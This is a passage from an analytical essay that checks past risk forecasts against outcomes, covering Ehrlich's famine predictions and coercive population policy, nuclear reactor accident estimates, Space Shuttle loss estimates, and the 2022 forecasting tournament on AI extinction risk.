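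In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a list of new bets on trends such as rising temperatures, and he turned them all down. According to *Truth Serum*, a post on the economics blog *Bet On It*, Simon compared his forecasts to predicting better performances at the next Olympics and said the proposed bets were not about human well-being. His objection is reasonable, though the metal prices in the 1980 bet don't directly measure well-being either. That bet tested commodity prices over one decade. It has almost no bearing on whether Ehrlich was right about famine, which the famine statistics are enough to settle.

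### Leaving out adaptation

Ehrlich projected two trends forward, rising population and lagging food supply, shortly before both began to change. According to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, world population growth peaked at 2.09% a year in 1968, the year the book came out. In the 1971 edition, he still saw "no sign" that most poor countries would move to smaller families.

Ehrlich knew about the new high-yield grains when he predicted famines. He called them the programme with the highest potential for reducing the famines, reported that they could at least double yields, and noted that farmers had already planted some 16 million acres. He also listed what could go wrong, such as pests, shortages of credit and unsuitable land, and advised planning on the pessimistic estimates until the new varieties had proved themselves. In 1971 he wrote that they could gain a decade or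 two at best.

Each of those doubts was sensible, but Ehrlich was wrong to treat an uncertain solution as no solution when he stated his forecast. If he had given the grains even a 50% chance of working, he could not also have written that hundreds of millions of people *would* starve. World3's standard run has a milder form of the same fault. Technology improves in the other scenarios because the modellers assume that it does, and none of the 1972 runs includes shortages raising prices and leading people to look for substitutes.

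But adaptation isn't automatic. Plant breeders had worked on those grains for two decades with no guarantee of success. A forecaster who assumes that someone will always find a solution makes the opposite mistake from Ehrlich's.

### Whether the warning prevented the famine

According to an author profile on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated the new grains, but he argued that falling birth rates, which his book had encouraged, were part of the reason the famines never came.

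The new grains came too early to be a response to Ehrlich's book. Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico had bred the wheat by the early 1960s, and the International Rice Research Institute released its best-known variety in 1966. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat that year. Its wheat crop jumped to about 16.5 million tonnes in 1967–68, from a previous record of about 12 million. Farmers were bringing in that harvest as the book went on sale. Earlier warnings about hunger did help persuade American foundations to pay for the breeding.

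Lower birth rates came too late to explain why the predicted famine did not happen. The United Nations estimates that the world had 3.55 billion people in 1968 and 4.44 billion in 1980. If growth had stayed at its peak of 2.09% a year, the 1980 figure would have been about 4.55 billion. The slowdown therefore reduced the 1980 population by about 100 million people, or 2%, nearly all of whom would have been children under twelve. Even if Ehrlich's book had caused the entire slowdown, a 2% smaller population could not have prevented famine on the predicted scale.

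Ehrlich had in any case closed off this defence in advance, by predicting mass starvation in spite of anything people did.

### What acting on the forecasts cost

In his last chapter, "What If I'm Wrong?", Ehrlich offered a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet. If he was right, his programme would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier". This would be a fair argument for a precaution that imposed little burden and that governments could reverse.

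Ehrlich endorsed a plan to stop sending food to countries considered beyond hope, a group that its authors thought probably included India. An Indian official had proposed sterilising every father of three or more children, and Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and sent helicopters, vehicles and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause". The United States did not adopt the food plan, which would have cut India off just as its harvests began to recover.

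India coerced people into sterilisation during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties. Officials had quotas to fill, and they withheld pay, licences and housing from people who refused. The Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed, counted about 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, nearly double that year's target. It also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

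How much Ehrlich was responsible for this is debatable. India's government had run a birth control programme since 1951, and the proposal to sterilise fathers came from India before Ehrlich wrote about it. The history site Bunk therefore overstates his influence on India when it introduces the Smithsonian article with the claim that his book "triggered a wave of repression around the world". But he and others who shared his forecast did help make coercion respectable abroad.

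The link between forecast and policy is more direct in China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) traces the core ideas of the one-child policy to Western science, particularly the Club of Rome's work. Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, brought them to China. According to a Law & Liberty review of Greenhalgh's research, he came across *The Limits to Growth* and *The Population Bomb* on a trip to Helsinki and apparently did not realise that many Western scientists disputed them.

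Song treated the population as an engineer treats a missile, as a system to steer towards a target. China already had about a billion people, but he set a target of under 700 million for 2080 and calculated that reaching it would require close to one child per woman, starting at once. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song altered the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and then persuaded China's leaders that the result was scientific. Officials were already urging couples to stop at one child in 1979, so the model may have made an emerging policy stricter, and it also made one child look like the only rational limit.

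Chinese women had nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, after a decade of state pressure but before the one-child policy began. In 1983, at the height of enforcement, China's health ministry recorded about 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. The government ended the one-child limit at the start of 2016 and has since encouraged larger families, with little success. The population has been shrinking since 2022.

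## Nuclear power: underestimated accidents, overestimated benefits and the cost of restriction

Ehrlich predicted a disaster that did not happen. American nuclear planners, by contrast, seem to have underestimated the risk of reactor accidents. They also expected the country to have about ten times as many reactors by 2000 as it did. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany and Japan shut down working reactors, which gave economists a rare chance to estimate the cost of a restriction.

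### How Rasmussen's team reached one in 20,000

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had no credible figure for the chance of a serious accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes two early estimates. One implied that a fleet of 1,000 reactors might have two major accidents a year. The other put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per reactor per year. The AEC's staff thought these estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish them.

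In 1972 the AEC began another study of reactor accidents, directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The study took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), AEC officials had hoped to use the study to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

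Rasmussen's team used a method now called probabilistic risk assessment. They were most concerned about a core melt. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and can release its radioactivity.

The analysis starts with a failure, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe. The engineers then draw an event tree, a diagram with two branches for each safety system, one if it works and one if it fails. After a pipe break, the relevant systems are electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that traps radioactivity inside the building, and the containment building itself. Four systems give 2⁴, or 16, sequences, but many of them can't happen because the other systems need electricity.

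The probability of an accident sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the probability of a core melt by this route is one in a million per reactor-year. Adding the probabilities of all such routes gives the total probability of a core melt.

The NRC study used fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, to estimate how often a system fails. In its electricity supply example, the safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls. Losing either one stops them, so the two probabilities, 0.001 each, add up to 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators are both out, so those probabilities multiply. If the grid fails 5% of the time and the diesels 2%, that gives 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The study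 continued down to parts such as pumps and valves, and took most of the failure rates from other industries, because reactors had not run long enough for anyone to measure them.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the failures are independent. If there is also a 0.002 chance of a flood that takes out both the grid and the diesels, the chance of losing alternating current roughly triples, from 0.001 to 0.003, and buying better diesels will not bring it back down. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Rasmussen's team knew about them and worked hard to find them, but nobody can prove that such a search is complete. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the grid connection, and the resulting tsunami disabled all but one of the site's emergency diesel generators.

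The team estimated the total chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a melt each year. According to the study, most melts would do little harm outside the plant. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year that an accident at one of the 100 plants would quickly kill 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre.

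### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

These comparisons appeared in an executive summary that far more people read than the study itself. After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but criticised how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They called the study "inscrutable" and its summary a poor description of its contents.

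The reviewers found errors in both directions. The team had probably given too little weight to common-cause failures, which made the estimate too low. But it had also made the estimate too high by using cautious regulatory assumptions and giving no credit for operators who improvise, as workers had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which errors were larger and were sure only that the study had "greatly understated" its margin of error. Lewis later agreed in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

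Uncertainty about an accident rate usually raises the expected number of accidents, even when the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be above or below one in 20,000, and the uncertainty follows the log-normal curve that Rasmussen's team used for failure rates, on which "five times higher" and "five times lower" are equally likely. If the true rate has a 90% chance of lying within a factor k of the middle value, the average rate is the middle value multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(k)/1.645. For k = 5, the average is 1.6 times the middle value, or about 1 in 12,000. For k = 30, it is 8.5 times, or about 1 in 2,400. The average rises because a rate 30 times higher adds many more accidents than a rate 30 times lower removes. This result depends on the shape of the curve, but estimates made by multiplying many uncertain numbers tend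 to have that shape.

Industry analysts thought the reviewers had been too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work by the utilities' research institute, judged that the core-melt figure was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It still found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, reports the same institute's milder verdict that the study may have understated the error bounds, but not necessarily "greatly".

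The regulator, the NRC, agreed with the reviewers. On 18 January 1979, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable (NRC, 1979).

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators failed, the reactor shut down automatically, and a valve that had opened to relieve the pressure stuck open. Cooling water escaped, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had ranked unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error among the main sources of risk, ahead of the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the NRC was not acting on this ranking. The study's most useful forecast was therefore its list of likely causes, which can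 be right even if the estimate of total risk is wrong. The accident revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment, which the NRC now counts among its most powerful tools.

### The record by 2011

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, put the world's operating experience by the time of Fukushima at 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, that experience should have produced 0.5 to 0.75 core melts. They count three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima), or five if each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima counts separately, which is four to ten times the expected number. If the estimated rate had been right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would have been at most 4%.

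This comparison is unfair to Rasmussen in some ways. His team studied water-cooled reactors in the United States, using two plants as models. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core and no Western-style containment building, and the team did not consider it. The Fukushima reactors belonged to the same General Electric family as one of the two model plants, but they stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

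American reactors alone had run for about 3,600 reactor-years by 2011. At the estimated rate, the expected number of core melts over that period was 0.18, and the chance of at least one was about one in six. One happened, so the American record is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low. The record would have looked much worse in the spring of 1979, when the country had already had a core melt in under 500 reactor-years.

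Nuclear accidents are also hard to count. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that there is no authoritative public record of them and that the definition of an accident is fuzzy. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island would be hard to classify in Rasmussen's scheme, because his team treated every core as either fully melted or intact.

The case against later, lower estimates is stronger. Sornette and colleagues report that regulators have accepted core-damage figures as low as one in 500,000 per reactor-year for new plants. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) used Bayesian statistics to compare the industry's estimates with the accident record. He concluded that the record rules out those estimates with high confidence, even if safety standards have varied across time and place.

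Because three to five events are too few for firm conclusions, Sornette and colleagues also examined 99 incidents, large and small, that had each killed someone or done more than $50,000 of damage. The chance that a loss exceeded a given size S fell in proportion to 1/S^0.7. Losses ten times as large were therefore only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size added about twice as much expected damage as the one before. Risk assessments from the 1970s underestimated the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. After Chernobyl the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but the proportion that grew into very expensive ones did not detectably change, so operators had apparently not become better at keeping incidents from escalating.

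A follow-up with more data, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), attributes nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946 to Fukushima. It also forecast a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. The ten years ended in April 2025 without one. Since a 50% forecast treats both outcomes as equally likely, this is almost no evidence for or against the model.

### One in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle

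The Space Shuttle is a clearer test, because it flew often enough to distinguish between the rival estimates. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, asked people at NASA to estimate the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle. Working engineers gave figures of roughly 1 in 100, while managers gave 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

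The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights is 39% if the risk of loss per flight is 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

Feynman collected the estimates after the first loss, so they may be subject to the bias that Lerch and colleagues described, in which people judge forecasters only after a disaster. But the result hardly changes if we count only the 110 flights after *Challenger*, one of which failed. The engineers' figure implies a 67% chance of at least one failure in 110 flights, and the managers' figure implies 0.1%. Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights, for which NASA later estimated a risk of about 1 in 10.

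*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* disaster to defend estimates of AI risk against the complaint that they have no objective basis. The engineers who warned against the launch also had to rely on judgement, because they had no large statistical trials. But they could examine scorched rubber seals from earlier flights. That is a large difference from AI risk estimates, though it may be one of degree, as the paper argues.

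### When the argument itself may be wrong

The managers' 1 in 100,000 and the nuclear industry's smallest figures share a weakness that a widely cited paper sets out in general form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound)

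where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and that disaster would still be unlikely in that case, again one in 1,000. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. The table applies the same two assumptions to larger estimates.

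| Estimate in the report | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000000999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001001 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.00004995 | 0.000001 | 0.00005095 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0999 | 0.000001 | 0.099901 |

The correction is therefore far larger than a one-in-a-billion estimate but changes Rasmussen's core-melt figure by only 2%, though a larger chance of a flaw would change it more. The Shuttle managers' figure falls in between. If there was a 10% chance that their reasoning was wrong, and a 1 in 50 risk per flight if it was, the second term is 0.002, which is 200 times the figure they gave.

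Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments fail. One analysis of medical papers suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do. Hospital staff give the wrong dose 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, so the chance that it's sound is the product of three probabilities. If each is 99%, the argument has a 97% chance of being sound. A risk estimate that treats the failures of the grid and the diesel generators as independent has a flawed model, even if its arithmetic is correct, because one flood can disable both.

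Ord and colleagues agree that when an estimate is middling, unknown flaws in the argument could just as well make the true risk lower as higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any other value is higher. By the same logic, doubt about the argument should lower an estimate of 99%. Anyone who uses the formula to question assurances of safety also has to apply it to near-certain predictions of doom.

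The weak point of the formula is P(disaster | unsound), which no one knows how to measure. A critic can make almost any activity look dangerous by choosing a large enough value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the estimate should not be taken at face value, but this does not mean the collider was dangerous. For billions of years, cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars with more energy than the collider produces, and this argument for safety is largely independent of the calculations about black holes. Adding independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are wrong, so a good test of an AI system's safety case (the structured argument that the system is safe enough for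 a stated use) is whether it rests on several independent arguments.

### Too cheap to meter

Forecasts of nuclear power's benefits were less accurate than forecasts of its accidents. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary nuclear power or fusion, which the AEC was then researching in secret. Many engineers at the time expected reactors to do no better than compete with coal, so the phrase is a poor guide to expert opinion. Strauss also predicted in the same sentence that great regional famines would end, which was closer to the truth than Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass famine.

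The official forecasts of capacity are better evidence, because planners relied on them. In the early 1970s the AEC expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. In 2000 the country had 104. The International Atomic Energy Agency's global forecasts were wrong by a similar factor. In 1973–74 it expected 3,600 to 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, and the actual figure was about 350. At the core-melt rate estimated in the NRC study, the 1,000 reactors the AEC expected would have a 1 in 20 chance of a core melt each year, but the study rejects this calculation on the ground that later reactors would be safer.

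The benefits of nuclear power were overestimated partly because forecasters extrapolated from past growth, as Toffler's *Future Shock* did. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades. At that rate it would have grown sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. Forecasters also underestimated the cost of building reactors. The US Energy Information Administration found in 1986 that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times the first estimates, before interest.

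Stricter rules raised the cost of nuclear power, especially after Three Mile Island, and its supporters often blame regulation for the shortfall in reactors. But the market for new reactors had already weakened before that accident, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. There is still dispute over how much of the shortfall was due to safety rules and how much to weak demand, high interest rates and bad management, so the 900 missing reactors can't be used to measure the harm done by restriction.

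### What nuclear power saved, and what closing it cost

Nuclear power's largest benefit so far may be cleaner air. In 2013 the NASA climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009.

They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the same electricity, with coal replacing the reactors that ran most of the time and gas replacing the rest, which made the mix 95% coal. They then multiplied the electricity by each source's average number of deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), which was about 29 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. The death rates for fossil fuels could be four times higher or lower, so the total could be as low as about 460,000 or, as World Nuclear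 News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* reports, more than 7.5 million. By the same method, nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths.

The result depends heavily on coal. If gas had replaced every reactor, the total would be about nine tenths lower, at under 200,000. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the paper for comparing nuclear power only with fossil fuels and for using the worst figures for coal. In a *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen denied treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels, and pointed out that they had given averages with full ranges. Their defence of the coal figures is fair. The comparison with fossil fuels is also reasonable for the 1970s and 1980s, when wind and solar power were negligible, though some countries might have built more dams or used less electricity.

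Another critic, Rabilloud, received a harsher reply. The *Response to comment by Rabilloud* (2013) begins by noting his affiliation with an anti-nuclear group, which is irrelevant to whether he was right.

Kharecha and Hansen are also stricter about their estimate of nuclear deaths than about their estimate of coal deaths. They suspect that the nuclear figure, 4,900, is far too high because it is based on the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation cause some deaths. Estimates of deaths from coal smoke depend on a similar assumption, although the evidence for harm at everyday levels is stronger for smoke. Even if the assumption is right for radiation and the coal figure is four times too high, nuclear power still causes far fewer deaths than coal.

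This estimate measures the benefit of nuclear power while reactors were running. Measuring the cost of restricting it requires a case in which a government closed reactors. In Japan, nuclear generation fell by 63% in the fiscal year after Fukushima and fossil fuel generation rose by 26%, according to Kharecha and Hansen. Imported fuel was expensive, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

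*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, studied how the higher electricity prices affected people's health. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, so the economists compared electricity use and deaths across regions. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. These cities held 28% of the population, so the same rate across Japan would mean about 4,600. For comparison, they cite 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation around Fukushima and none, at that point, from radiation.

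However, the government and the power companies also urged people to save electricity, most strongly where supplies were shortest, so some of the effect attributed to prices may have come from these campaigns. The cost of imported fuel also depended on world markets and a falling yen. The closures did not make the deaths unavoidable, because a government that closes reactors can subsidise heating for old people. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would raise the total.

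Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to train a statistical model of which plants run under which conditions, then estimated how they would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from some 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths still the largest part.

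Critics often object that the model holds the rest of the energy system fixed. The decision to give up nuclear power helped sustain political support for wind and solar, and a Germany that kept its reactors might have built less of both. The cost would then be lower than the model estimates, though nobody has a good way to calculate by how much.

Another objection is that the benefit of closing reactors, fewer accidents, depends on the kind of probability that Lewis and colleagues distrusted. The breakeven probability is the accident risk at which closing the reactors and keeping them would have the same expected cost. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, a little under €200 billion. If an accident in Germany cost €200 billion, closing eight reactors at €3 billion to €8 billion a year would break even at a risk between 1 in 530 and 1 in 200 per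 reactor-year. The worldwide rate of large releases up to 2011, counting Chernobyl and all three Fukushima reactors, was at most about 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year.

At that historical rate, the closures would be worth their cost only if an accident cost more than €900 billion. The highest estimate for Fukushima from the Japan Center for Economic Research, a think tank, is about 81 trillion yen, or roughly €650 billion. So even someone who distrusts engineers' estimates and uses only the accident record can conclude that the German closures cost more than they saved. An accident upwind of a large city could be far worse than Fukushima, and some people would pay a premium to rule that out. But they would also have to weigh that risk against the deaths coal smoke causes every year.

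## The 2022 existential-risk tournament: can a probability of AI catastrophe be checked?

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* could eventually check its core-melt estimate against thousands of reactor-years of experience. AI catastrophe has no comparable record, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell good estimates from bad ones. Their most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and Philip Tetlock helped to organise. The proposal behind it, *Improving judgments of existential risk*, says that debates about existential risks stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

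The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general, and about 30 of them answered as AI experts.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, which the organisers later combined into mixed teams. In the fourth and final stage, each team could also read another team's forecasts and reasons. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions whose answers would be known early, and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

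The two main questions about AI concerned catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as AI reducing the population below 5,000.

### Paying people to predict each other

No forecaster would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so for questions about years after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person more the closer their forecast came to the other group's median.

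Their example shows why this might produce honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, or all say 100 million after a quick web search, and nobody would gain by giving a different answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and expect research to lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing the research too.

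Karger and colleagues tested the method in a randomised experiment. Forecasters who tried to predict each other's forecasts were as accurate as forecasters who expected a score based on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. In another study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

The method works less well for AI extinction, because research does not lead everyone to the same answer. The participants still disagreed widely after months of debate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that participants in any future tournament could start from the medians the first one published.

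According to a summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute, participants gave their own probability of extinction and separately predicted the other participants' forecasts, but their reward depended only on those predictions. The published estimates of extinction risk therefore depend on the participants' honesty and care.

The participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts. This is good evidence for low estimates only if skill at predicting colleagues implies skill at predicting the next century. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts, and that the superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting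 one another. Superforecasters are a fairly small community, and many have spent years discussing forecasts together.

### The estimates and why they didn't converge

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
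| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasts varied even more within each group than between the group medians. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ranged from almost zero to 1%.

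Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this would be less puzzling if participants were looking for support for views they already held than if they were patiently weighing evidence, since the questions were so distant that they would never face embarrassment over the answers. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

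Participants also offered more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, did not notice anyone with substantial machine-learning expertise among the people he met. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying that the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and that many superforecasters took recent AI progress for the usual hype. Other participants found it hard to settle anything in written comment threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been those most committed to the subject.

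A survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament gives more reason to doubt the exact numbers. It asked a sample of 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of AI extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. The institute then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the wording probably affects them less, but the survey did not test them.

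Part of the disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful. To separate this from the rest, the institute surveyed participants after the tournament and asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can replace human labour in general, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times higher, so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

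The two groups agreed much more when the institute asked what to do. Although their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold, both put more of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks into AI than into any other danger. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. They put nuclear risk first in another question, which asked how to divide $50 billion from scratch.

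### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI.

| Probability given to the AI progress that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
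| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each line the experts did better, by a factor of two to four. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so the factors can't be multiplied as if they were independent, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. It is safer to count the results as one large surprise that the experts came closer to predicting.

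Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

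Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts working in their own fields, but they did worse on the AI questions that have answers. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 recommendation that anyone who used the tournament's numbers at all should use the superforecasters'. They reasoned that trained forecasters usually do better than specialists.

Neither group did very well. The typical participant easily beat educated members of the public but lost to two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule therefore had the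 same advantage as Gilbert's imaginary forecaster who never warned of a tornado, but it would also have given no warning of the Olympiad result.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But worried and unworried participants had been about equally accurate so far. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on risk by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the check could easily have missed a modest relationship. For now, though, the tournament's accuracy scores are not evidence for 0.38% over 3%, or the reverse.

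More of the tournament's questions can be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think better tournaments would not solve the problem. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

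They think induction, or estimating from similar past events, fails because there is no usable reference class, though they concede that this is a matter of degree.

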